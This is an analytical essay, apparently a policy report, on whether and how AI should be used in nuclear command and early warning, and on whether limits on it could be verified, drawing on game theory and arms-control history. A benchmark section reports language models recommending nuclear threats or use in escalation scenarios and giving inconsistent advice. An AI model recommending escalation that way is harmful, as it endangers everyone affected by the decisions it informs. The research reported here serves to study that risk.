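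The models played leaders in a contest that always ended with a winner, which gives a player little reason to compromise. An assistant that lists options for a general has a different job. Twenty-one games is also a small sample, especially once divided by model and deadline.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. Eight American and Chinese models recommended a course of action from a fixed list, answering every version of each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE, from China's Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, also Chinese. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended using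 the weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, and it also most often recommended not escalating at all.

The models' inconsistency is more relevant to decision support. When models were asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. An officer who asked once would not see the other recommendations the model might have given. Answers also depended on the country being advised. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier tests in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States. Jensen and colleagues also cite work in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

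This benchmark has no right answers. A nuclear threat might be good advice in some of the scenarios, and advice to North Korea perhaps should differ from advice to France. The researchers stress that their multiple-choice format does not reproduce how militaries use, or should use, such models. They also set the software to vary its answers, as is common. A military could make the answers more consistent by changing that setting, but consistent advice can still be bad. Both studies concern advice, and neither tested the kind of software that would classify a heat signal as a missile, so they don't support any claim about how often AI would raise a false warning.

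### The case for letting AI help

Horowitz argues that much of the pessimism assumes militaries will behave foolishly. Militaries want their systems to work, and they test them. Tired or badly trained people also make mistakes in war, and software could prevent some of those mistakes.

His most important point is that software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders longer to think, and people think more carefully when they are not rushed. The extra minutes could also help them discover that a warning was false. *Out of the Loop Again* adds that AI could reduce missed attacks as well as false alarms. Missing fewer attacks would help deterrence, because an enemy who expects a first strike to go unnoticed has more reason to try one.

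How much time AI could save is uncertain. AI cannot make a missile come into radar view sooner, so part of the wait would remain. A military might also use the saved minutes to launch earlier instead of giving the president longer to decide. Shanahan accepts that better warning could be stabilising in some cases, but thinks the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. The two views are compatible if AI speeds up the assessment and the leader's deadline stays the same, which a rule about AI alone would not guarantee.

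AI can also strengthen human control outside the warning chain. The Pentagon continuously checks the people who work with nuclear weapons for problems such as debts, drug use or security violations. Lin suggests that AI could flag cases for a human to review and help confirm people's identity at the door, for example by how they walk. Each side would presumably want the other to do this well, so a ban on all AI in nuclear forces would make little sense.

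### Which uses are less risky?

Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI in nuclear forces less risky, and the table applies them to three uses. Lin discusses maintenance and recommended responses himself, but the entries for warning are a rougher judgment based on his conditions.

| Condition | Predicting which parts will fail | Judging whether an attack is under way | Recommending a response |
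|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Yes | No | No |
| Companies use something similar | Yes | Partly | Hardly |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Very little | Very little |
| People can compare the output with a known right answer | Yes | On quiet days; attacks only in simulation | No |
| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | Only if the older system and its crews remain | Yes, if planners still write their own options |
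| Somebody can prevent the worst result | Yes | Until launch | Until launch |

Lin warns against adding the conditions up into a score, because they measure different things, but in general a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. For early warning, the fifth condition is the easiest for a government to change. It can keep the old system running beside the new one and keep paying people who know how to use the old one, but governments often buy new systems partly to save that money.

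### What would "human control" have to mean?

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said "in some form" that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. That qualifier matters because the seven include Russia, which did not accept a US invitation in 2024 to match the allied pledge.

The Lima statement covers only the decision, so it would allow Lin's automated chain. The 2022 allied wording covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" the decision, which seems to rule the chain out. But Lin finds it unclear whether the "loop" in such promises includes assessing warnings or recommending targets, and Shanahan points out that the allied text does not mention AI. The State Department included the same phrase in its draft of a later declaration on responsible military AI, but the published version, which about sixty countries endorsed,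 omits it and does not mention nuclear weapons.

Lin prefers terms such as "meaningful human control" because they at least direct attention to what the human does. In proposals described by The Straits Times, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University argues that Washington and Beijing should agree on what that phrase means, because otherwise they could use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. His paper came out of a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, and neither government has publicly endorsed it.

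To share a definition of "informing", the two countries would first have to agree on which steps it covers. If it includes everything that shapes a president's view of a crisis, it includes Maven and the intelligence summaries that language models help to write, and neither military is likely to give those up. If it covers only the path from the missile-warning sensors to the leader, it leaves out the indirect routes that worry Shanahan. For those he suggests disclosure, so that leaders know when generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind a nuclear option. Disclosure would be a very small burden for the military, but a leader told that AI contributed to part of a briefing may not know what to do with that information.

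The two governments would also have to agree on what the human does. A useful test is whether the officer could discover that the software was wrong. That requires evidence that has not passed through the software, enough time to examine it, and permission to hold the warning back. The definition of the human's role would have to apply even in a crisis, when American site commanders may already drop a safeguard. The agreement would also have to specify whether "AI" includes older rule-based systems, since otherwise each side could exempt its software by relabeling it.

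Saltini and Pan would rather have countries agree on a result, such as a maximum yearly chance of accidental launch, and let each decide how to achieve it. This suits countries with very different forces, and it would permit AI that reduces false alarms. But each government would be judging its own compliance using probabilities that nobody can measure well, and a general who wanted the software could probably find an event tree that put the risk within the limit.

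A narrower rule might be easier to keep. Each side could use AI in early warning but preserve at least one route from the sensors to the leader on which people read the data without AI. Horowitz thinks even the United States and China may share an interest in human involvement in early warning. A state that broke this rule would save some salaries and perhaps a minute or two, but would lose its best chance of noticing that its software had failed. That is a poor trade for a country that can wait out an attack and still retaliate. It looks better to a country that plans to launch on warning, because those minutes may decide whether its missiles launch before they are destroyed.

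## Can a limit on AI in nuclear command be verified, and must it be?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues that any agreement limiting AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". On this view, if China promised to keep at least one route from its sensors to its leaders on which people read the data without AI, nobody in Washington could tell whether it had kept the promise.

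Lin argues that the Cold War treaties were possible because satellites could watch a country dig missile silos, build submarines and test missiles. AI work happens indoors, where satellites can't see it, and much of it is done in civilian organizations. On-site inspectors would do little better. They cannot know what a computer is doing unless they see the code running on it, and a state determined to cheat could disguise the purpose of that code fairly easily. Lin therefore wants nuclear states to limit their own use of AI rather than rely on each other's promises.

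Inspecting software may be less hopeless than he suggests. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes an approach in which governments first agree on what to share: a model's weights (its internal values), code, training data and logs, with privacy protections so that nobody has to hand over everything. Wehsener and colleagues mention zero-knowledge reviews, which use cryptography to prove that a program has a certain property without revealing the program itself. These methods could help show that a warning model passes an agreed test. They would not show that the inspected model is the one connected to the sensors, or that it will still be there next week, because a technician can replace software in minutes, while a state needs years to replace its missiles.

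In an automated launch system, the connections matter more than the code, because inspectors would want to know whether any route leads from a computer to a launch without going through a person. Their hosts could easily show them a route that includes a person, but would find it very hard to prove that no other route exists. Chinese inspectors might need to see nearly all of the American system's 250 or more components, which no American general would allow.

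### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a model that explains this kind of refusal. State B might arm itself in secret, and state A wants to prevent that. The two also have a dispute, for instance over territory, so A can reward B's restraint with better terms. Each round goes like this:

1. A either offers B a settlement or takes a costly step such as an attack or an arms race, which ends the game.
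2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends in conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. This costs k and succeeds with probability λ.
4. If the investment succeeds, A finds out at once. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open.

B has no reason to cheat secretly when:

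δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]C ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. W is what B can expect from a conflict once it has the new arms, and V is what it gets if A catches and punishes it. The left side is the chance that the cheating comes to light, multiplied by C, the value that an agreement creates by sparing both sides the cost of arms and conflict. A can offer B up to C for complying and withdraw it if B cheats. δ is again the weight on the future. The greater the temptation, the higher τ has to be.

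B needs protection too, because inspectors may learn things that would help A win a war. If they learn too much, A will do better by using the information than by keeping the agreement. The model therefore also requires that what A could get by exploiting B's openness, plus what B could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming, not exceed the total that the two have to share. This puts an upper limit on τ. A deal that relies on inspections is possible only if A needs no more monitoring than B can safely allow. If A needs a 60 percent chance of detection and B can safely allow only 40 percent, they will not agree, even though both would be better off with a deal.

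Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Without those inspections, the world could not be sure the programs had ended, and that uncertainty contributed to the 2003 war.

In the model, the obstacle to a deal is that inspectors checking whether B was complying would also find other secrets nearby. If they could learn only whether B was complying, B could let them look as closely as A liked, and a deal would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat.

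NC3 secrets are among the most dangerous to share. An inspector who checked that humans pass on the launch order would learn where they do so. An enemy that destroyed those sites could leave the missiles intact but without orders, as Soviet leaders feared when they built Perimeter. An inspector who studied the warning software might learn which signals it ignores, and so how to hide an attack or fake one.

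Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for a state that controls its press and keeps the relevant sites under military control, because inspectors there would learn more that was not already public. China fits that description better than the United States does, and its nuclear force is smaller, so it would probably reveal more if each side inspected the same number of sites.

But Coe and Vaynman leave out the case in which B would not arm even without an agreement, which they call uninteresting because no deal is needed. The state in the earlier example that would lose 90 a year by automating launch is close to this case. Its temptation is negative, so it complies even if nobody is watching. If the temptation is positive but small, A may be able to rely on its own spies, intercepts and satellites. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal, and A learns nothing from it that it could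 not have learned anyway.

### Telling military uses from civilian ones

The technology itself also affects how much monitoring a deal needs and how much inspections would reveal. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it is used in the armed forces and the economy. They examined 24 weapon technologies and 29 attempts to control them.

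| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognize | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: the best prospects | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restrict inspectors' access |
| Military use hard to recognize | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections of a narrow set of activities | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

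Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination the "dead zone" because states need close inspections but can't accept what the inspections would reveal. They did not test the theory on NC3, since their data exclude communications and other supporting technologies.

AI that sorts sensor data seems to belong in the dead zone. A model that finds missile launchers in satellite images looks much like one that finds damaged crops, and militaries use similar models in conventional war. An inspector checking the nuclear model would also learn about the conventional ones.

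An automated launch system is harder to classify. Its computers and cables look ordinary, but it has only one use, which makes it more like nuclear technology. States have accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear technology partly because the inspections reveal little about the rest of the armed forces. However, a launch system would be installed among the most secret equipment a state owns, so inspecting it would still risk exposing military secrets.

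A technology can become easier to recognize over time. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, largely because missiles were hard to tell from space rockets. By the 1970s missiles were in underground silos at isolated sites, while civilian rockets took off from launch centers above ground. Nuclear states could try something similar by making every launch depend on a visible physical step, such as two people turning keys. That would help, but it would not prove that there was no hidden way to launch without that step.

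### How much detection is enough?

If inspections are so hard to arrange, how much would the two sides lose by doing without them? Let g be a state's gain from defection in a year, q the chance that the other side detects it that year, and D what detection would cost the defector. On average, cheating brings g − q × D. Compliance therefore pays when:

q × D ≥ g

This is a simpler version of Coe and Vaynman's condition for B. The table shows how much detection it requires.

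| Gain from defection | Detection needed if D = 20 | Detection needed if D = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −90 | None | None |
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 25% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | Even certain detection is not enough |

With D = 20, a gain of 1 requires one-tenth as much monitoring as a gain of 10. So high confidence is unnecessary when the gain is small, though Lin may be right that nobody can verify an agreement with high confidence. Much of the literature on verifying AI agreements assumes that the gain is large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for instance, plans for states that might spend billions to get around the monitoring of AI development.

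Leaks could give a state about a 5 percent chance of detecting a secret launch system in a given year. That would be the case if 50 people knew about the system and each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it that year. A larger project would be easier to discover, and a stricter police state would make each person less likely to talk.

Perimeter is a useful check on these numbers. It went on duty in 1985, and Blair published his account of it in 1993. A system has about a 66 percent chance of staying secret for eight years if the yearly chance of discovery is 5 percent, and less than half of one percent if it is 50 percent. If nobody outside found out about Perimeter before 1993, its history is consistent with the 5 percent rate and very unlikely under the 50 percent rate. American intelligence had tracked the test in 1984, but the launches looked ordinary.

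The case shows that a finished system can stay hidden for years, contrary to the model's assumption that A learns of successful arming at once. But one case can't establish a detection rate. Nobody had promised not to build such a system, so nobody was checking for a violation, and the Soviet state had collapsed by the time Blair's witnesses talked.

An unverified agreement on launch authority is therefore reasonable if the gain is about 1, and risky if it is about 10. A ban on AI in early warning is a worse candidate for an unverified agreement. The gain would probably be larger, and the software would be harder to detect because it resembles permitted software. A strict ban would also make the United States remove equipment it already uses, since its early-warning sensors contain simpler forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework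 for AI Integration*.

### Where the calculation could go wrong

D is hard to estimate because it depends on what the other side would do. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a small temptation, a state gained 2 by automating alone but lost 6 a year once both had automated. If it cheats for a year and its rival then finds out and automates for good, D = 6δ/(1 − δ). A patient government with δ = 0.9 would face a D of 54, so a detection chance of about 4 percent would deter it. For an impatient one with δ = 0.5, D is only 6, and deterring it would take a detection chance of about 33 percent.

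If automating in response to cheating would only hurt the rival itself, nobody will believe that it would do so. The penalty for cheating would then be embarrassment, canceled talks or trade measures, and Beijing has suspended arms talks before without obvious harm to itself. The rival may also keep quiet about a violation it detects, in which case the cheater may suffer very little. If Washington learned of a Chinese system from an agent in the missile force, for example, it could lose the agent by publishing the evidence.

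Governments can also misjudge how much others expect to gain from automating. With the accident rates used earlier, American analysts might conclude that China would lose 90 by automating and so needs no monitoring, while a Chinese general who trusts the engineers expects to gain 9. With D = 20, deterring him would take a 45 percent chance of detection. Deterrence depends on the gain he believes in, which foreigners have little way of measuring. The Biological Weapons Convention is a warning against going without monitoring. It has no formal verification and, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, it "has been notoriously violated".

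The condition also does not account for how much a state would lose if its rival cheated. In the earlier example, a state that complied lost 100 a year on average if its rival automated. Even a 5 percent chance that the rival had automated would mean an expected loss of 5 a year, so the state has good reason to want more evidence than deterrence strictly requires. This risk is a strong argument for gathering intelligence. It is a weak argument for rejecting the agreement, because staying out would not protect the state and it loses nothing by keeping the promise.

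More monitoring can do harm if it produces false accusations, which Coe and Vaynman's model does not allow for. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that China is cheating, and that American intelligence would report a violation 50 percent of the time if China were cheating and 5 percent of the time if it were not. Only about 9 percent of such reports would be correct. In an assurance game, a false report could persuade Washington to build the system that both sides wanted to avoid.

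Spying on the other side's nuclear computers is also risky because the victim may be unable to tell whether the intruder wants to read its software or disable it. The Straits Times' report on the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue opens with a scenario in which AI interferes with a nuclear command network, leaving a government minutes to decide whether its rival has attacked.

### What the two sides could show without opening their code

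The dialogue and incident channel announced in September 2026 include no verification or enforcement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, therefore treats them as confidence-building measures, not arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars who give up on formal verification often turn to such measures. When a country would gain little by breaking the limit, these measures need only provide a little evidence of compliance or reduce that gain further, even though they seem weak compared with inspections.

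**Published doctrine** is the easiest measure. Each government could list the steps that a person must take between a warning and a launch, but a government could lie or change the rules later. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster and gave it 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). Still, a military trains its crews on its doctrine, so if the published rule required a human decision, the people building a secret automated system would know they were breaking it, and one of them might leak the system's existence. This would probably help Beijing more than Washington, since leaks are more common in the United States.

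**Testing standards** would show what each military expects of its software. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that much military AI began as commercial technology, so some standards are already public and governments can refer to them without revealing a classified program. Technical experts consulted by Wehsener and colleagues also thought states could agree on standards without exposing sensitive methods. But a military could publish a standard and ignore it, or test one version of the software and install another.

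Even honest tests can mislead. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, argues that Strategic Command's methods for estimating the reliability of its weapons and command procedures may give commanders false confidence. This matters because test results can change the gain from defecting. If shared methods convinced the Chinese general that the yearly risk of an accident was 1 in 10,000, his gain would fall from 9 to −90, and he would no longer need to be deterred. A test that made a dangerous system look safe would instead raise his gain from defecting.

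**Briefings on safeguards** would let each side ask questions. Officers could explain how crews check that an order is genuine and what they do if they lose contact with the leadership, without revealing codes or locations. The listeners could compare the answers with their own intelligence, and a lie would have to stay consistent for years. Leaving something out would be much easier than lying. In 1985, for example, a Soviet general could have described the ordinary launch procedure truthfully without mentioning Perimeter.

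**Unilateral reviews** don't require the other side's cooperation. The United States began a review of its nuclear safeguards in 2022, and Su and colleagues want such reviews to cover failures of AI models and threats to information security. A published summary would be weak evidence for Beijing, since the reviewers answer to the government they are reviewing and could leave out anything embarrassing. But if they find a fault and the military fixes it, China is safer whether or not it believes the summary. Lin favors this sort of self-restraint.

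**Joint exercises** could reveal habits that don't appear in any document. Officials from both countries might work through a false alarm together, using invented procedures to keep the real ones secret. Wehsener and colleagues ran an exercise in which players trusted human advice more than machine advice, but were still willing to leave doubtful AI systems running during the crisis to see how well they performed. An American who watched Chinese officers do the same would learn something worrying and useful. But the officers would know they were being watched, and might act more cautiously than in a real crisis.

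**Incident channels** would mainly help after something had gone wrong. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, partly because automated cyber exchanges could escalate faster than people can intervene. If a government reported its own malfunction, its rival would have good reason to believe the report because the admission is embarrassing. But a lack of reports could mean either that nothing had happened or that nobody had admitted it.

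All of these measures work better for rules that require something than for rules that forbid something. A state cannot easily prove that its warning system contains no AI, but it can let visitors meet the officers who read the sensor data without AI. The visitors could ask how those officers handled past alarms and give them a recorded case to judge. The host could stage this too, but to do so convincingly it would have to train people to read the data and keep them in practice, which would put most of the safeguard in place.

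## Have rivals kept earlier agreements on weapons they valued little?

If having little to gain from breaking an agreement is enough to make rivals keep it, they should have kept earlier agreements on weapons they didn't much want, even without inspections. They mostly did. The main exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated on a huge scale from the day it took effect.

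### What makes a limit desirable and feasible

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, reviews attempts to restrict weapons from ancient India to the present. Scharre and Lamberth ask whether a limit was desirable and feasible. States find a limit desirable when a weapon's horrors outweigh its military value. The horrors may be needless suffering, harm to civilians, or a threat to the political order or to stability in a crisis. A government weighs its wish to keep the weapon against its wish to deny it to its enemies, so desirability depends on both what it would gain by breaking the limit and how exposed it would be if its enemies had the weapon.

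A limit is feasible if states agree clearly on what it forbids, they can comply in practice and tell whether others do, and only a few countries need to join. Its legal status seems to matter little, which is mildly encouraging for the unsigned Lima statement.

Military value matters most in whether governments give up a weapon. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas but also far more useful, so governments kept them and largely gave up gas. Many successful bans cover weapons that were not very effective.

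Britain and Germany never used gas on each other in the Second World War but did bomb each other's cities, partly because the limit on gas was clearer. At first both tried to spare cities while attacking military targets, many of which were in or near them. On 24 August 1940 German bombers got lost at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. A stray bomb could look like a deliberate attack on a city, whereas any use of gas would clearly have crossed a line. By this reasoning, "no machine may launch nuclear weapons" is a better rule than one that allows AI in some parts of early warning and not others. But soldiers would have noticed gas at once, and Scharre and Lamberth doubt that a country could tell whether its rival was keeping to limits on AI in nuclear command.

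The table asks the same four questions of five agreements.

| Agreement | How useful did the forbidden thing seem? | How did the parties check? | Did they keep it? | What does it show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Little; missiles on the ground did the job | Own observation; visits to any bases on the moon | Yes, as far as is known | A ban can last while good substitutes remain legal |
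| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Little; submarines were better | Own observation | Yes, as far as is known | States leave out what they want to keep |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Somewhat, but dangerous to both | Crews watched each other | Mostly | Rivals can restrain something they are already doing |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Little to Washington, a lot to Moscow | No inspections | By the United States, not by the Soviet Union | Rivals can value the same weapon very differently |
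| Ban on blinding lasers (1995) | Somewhat, but legal lasers did nearly as well | No inspections | Yes, as far as is known | A narrow ban costs little |

### Bombs in orbit and on the seabed

The Outer Space Treaty forbids placing weapons of mass destruction in space, or weapons of any kind on the moon. A bomb in orbit would pass over its target only at certain times, while a missile in a silo was ready at any moment. The treaty allows long-range missiles because they only pass through space and are not stationed there, so both superpowers kept the weapons they relied on.

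The Soviet Union still came close to violating the treaty. In the late 1960s it tested a missile designed to put a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it had completed a full circuit. American officials decided this was not a violation, because the weapon did not complete an orbit and the tests carried no nuclear warhead. Moscow evidently saw some use in attacking from orbit, and could get much of that benefit without openly breaking the treaty.

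A banned weapon can also become more valuable. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to put in orbit and use against satellites, which Russia denied. One explosion could disable many satellites, and the American military depends on them far more than it did in 1967, when the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit. If the accusation is right, Moscow now wants a weapon it had little use for during the ban's first half century.

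The Seabed Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor more than twelve miles from the coast. A fixed launcher there would have been a poor substitute for a submarine, which can move. In the negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted to ban all military uses of the seabed and open every installation to inspection. The United States wanted to ban only nuclear weapons, because it had surveillance sensors on the seabed that it considered essential. It also argued that inspections were unnecessary because a nuclear installation would be too large and elaborate to hide. Inspections would also have shown Soviet officers its non-nuclear equipment. The parties agreed to rely on their own observation. The United States kept its sensors, and both countries gave up seabed weapons that neither seemed to want.

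### Warships and lasers

The Incidents at Sea Agreement restricted harassment that the American and Soviet navies were already carrying out. In the 1960s their ships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and aimed guns at each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Harassment could help a navy gather intelligence or disrupt an exercise, but a collision could kill sailors on both sides and start a crisis that neither government had chosen.

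In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would avoid collisions, keep out of each other's formations and stop simulating attacks. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side had or where they could sail. Crews could see violations, and naval officers met every year to review complaints. By American accounts dangerous incidents became rarer, though they didn't stop. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage.

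A captain who broke these rules put his own ship at risk, much as a government that automated nuclear launch would endanger its own country. But the other captain could see the violation, whereas a rival government could not see that launch had been handed to software.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is closer to the software case because it has no inspections and covers a weapon that a state could develop in secret. It forbids laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. According to Scharre and Lamberth, no military has fielded one, though many could build them and would find them useful. Lasers that briefly dazzle an enemy remain legal, so a state that cheated would gain only the ability to make the blindness permanent. Automated launch also has a legal substitute, since a state can give a few generals authority to retaliate.

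### Two judgments of biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in November 1969, after a six-month review found that it gave no compelling military advantage. He warned of the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

A fair reading of this judgment is that biological weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons, and that such a country was better off if nobody had them. It was not a finding that the weapons didn't work. Secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a mass scale, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Washington probably gave them up partly because poorer countries might acquire them as a cheap answer to American nuclear weapons, so it had an interest in making them look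 useless. It was also under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam.

Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, which Moscow opposed until 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the two superpowers then negotiated the final text and removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. States signed the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. But the Soviet Union signed in bad faith, because its Central Committee had already approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons program at the end of 1971.

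The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the program as by far the largest any country has run. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under Biopreparat, which was civilian only in name. At least seven or eight plants were ready for a major war and could have started producing agents by the thousands of tons within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 agents along with the systems to deliver them.

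Moscow saw much more potential in these weapons than Washington did, partly because genetic engineering was just becoming possible, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Soviet officials hoped to create bacteria and viruses better suited to war than any found in nature, including strains that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics. Nixon's advisers were judging the weapons that existed in 1969.

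Some of the gain also went to scientists who wanted laboratories. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and they "played the military card", as Zilinskas puts it, to get genetic engineering into the country. A weapon could therefore be very valuable to its designers even if it was worth little to the Soviet Union as a whole.

The two militaries may also have had different wars in mind. Soviet bombers carrying sprays and small bombs could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg concludes that the targets were in Europe and China. A Soviet general planning for a long land war there could see uses for these weapons that didn't matter to an American planning to use missiles to deter an attack.

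Moscow may have believed that the Americans were cheating. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that a secret American program was continuing. The White House staff found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. After interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that this false information did not affect the decision to violate the convention. But *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that, according to the history he wrote with Zilinskas, Soviet officials appear to have produced more of an anthrax weapon because they thought the United States was doing the same. Both accounts can be true if the lie influenced one weapon but not the whole program. If the lie had an effect, it worked as suspicion does in an assurance game.

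Finally, if Washington complied, Moscow would be the only superpower with these weapons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) argues that states often use arms control to gain an advantage as well as to cooperate. A treaty without inspections favors whichever government is better at keeping secrets. No available document proves that Soviet leaders supported the convention for this reason. Zilinskas says the papers on the decision are still classified, and the former Biopreparat staff who have talked did not have the clearance to know their superiors' reasons. Any ranking of these motives is therefore partly guesswork.

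Nuclear weapons cannot explain the difference, because both countries had thousands of them. This is a problem for the argument that China would gain little by automating launch authority because it can already retaliate. By the same reasoning, an American analyst in 1972 could have wrongly concluded that a nuclear-armed Soviet Union had no use for anthrax.

### Getting caught

A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American suspicions grew after anthrax killed more than sixty people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, which Moscow blamed on contaminated meat. The breakthrough came only when the director of a Soviet weapons institute defected to Britain in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the convention took effect.

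American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow about its biological weapons program on as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show Soviet leaders debating how to cover up the program. According to Leitenberg, Gorbachev knew about it but repeatedly denied it to Western leaders. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the program existed and promised to end it. When Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, Russia's three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

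Moscow faced fairly light consequences for being caught. The United States did not restart its own program, and in July 1991 it signed a major treaty with Moscow on cutting nuclear forces. Detection was also slow, and the prospect of a late, light penalty could not have deterred a government that expected a large gain.

If the engineer Viktor Surikov was right, Soviet leaders chose differently on automated launch and rejected his fully automatic trigger for Perimeter. A leak from a weapons laboratory could kill Soviet citizens, but it would not start a nuclear war, and Soviet leaders could still decide whether to use the weapons. Surikov's trigger could have started a war by accident and taken the launch decision away from them. The convention is therefore a more direct warning about AI in early-warning systems, which officers and contractors want, than about automated launch.

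### Did the agreements cause the restraint?

States choose which agreements to sign, and they prefer to give up things they don't want. A state that complies with a ban on a weapon nobody wanted might therefore have behaved the same way without the ban.

Suppose states sign 45 weapons bans, keep the 40 that cover weapons nobody wants, and break the other five. They have kept 89 percent of their agreements, although no ban has changed any state's behavior.

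This matters less if we only want to know whether rivals will keep a limit that requires them to give up little, since the 40 kept bans are what the argument predicts. But those bans are not evidence that the limits were worth negotiating. The argument can also become circular. Historians conclude that seabed bombs were useless because nobody deployed them, and then use that uselessness to explain why nobody did. To avoid this, we need separate evidence of a weapon's value, such as what governments said beforehand or what they refused to give up in the negotiations.

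The United States renounced biological weapons more than two years before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, so the convention cannot have caused that decision, though it may have made it harder for later presidents to reverse. The Soviet Union signed the same convention but kept its weapons program. In both countries, policy followed how much the government valued the weapons.

Countries have also given up weapons without any agreement. Both superpowers demonstrated weapons that could destroy satellites, then canceled their programs in the 1980s without a treaty, according to Scharre and Lamberth. After public protests, the United States dropped plans for a European deployment of neutron bombs, which kill people but leave most buildings standing. If a treaty had existed in either case, people would probably have credited it for the restraint.

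Expanding bullets are better evidence that a ban can matter. They flatten inside the body and stop people more effectively than ordinary bullets, which is why police forces and hunters use them. Most armies have kept them off the battlefield since a ban in 1899, so they can't have given them up for being useless. The United States never joined that ban, yet it uses them only in narrow cases such as hostage rescue. This suggests that custom is part of the reason for this restraint. Armies also give up little by avoiding these bullets, because they have plenty of other ways to kill.

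The agreement on incidents at sea allows a before-and-after comparison, since the navies had been harassing each other for years before it. But the two governments signed it at a summit where they also limited their nuclear forces, and better relations could have made captains more careful even without the agreement. The yearly meetings continued after relations collapsed over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, so the navies evidently found them useful as more than a symbol of détente.

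*Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) disputes the common view that states sign only what they would do anyway. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses, allowed new early-warning radars only at the edges of a country, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could help guide defensive missiles. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, so it had accepted a limit on something it wanted to build. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down.

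Moscow probably would not have done that without the treaty, since the only objection to the radar was its location. In the same period, Soviet leaders were denying having a biological weapons program. Satellites could photograph the radar but not what was growing in a laboratory. The two cases also differ in other ways, including how much the military cared about each, but an agreement seems more likely to change a state's behavior when its rival can point to the violation.

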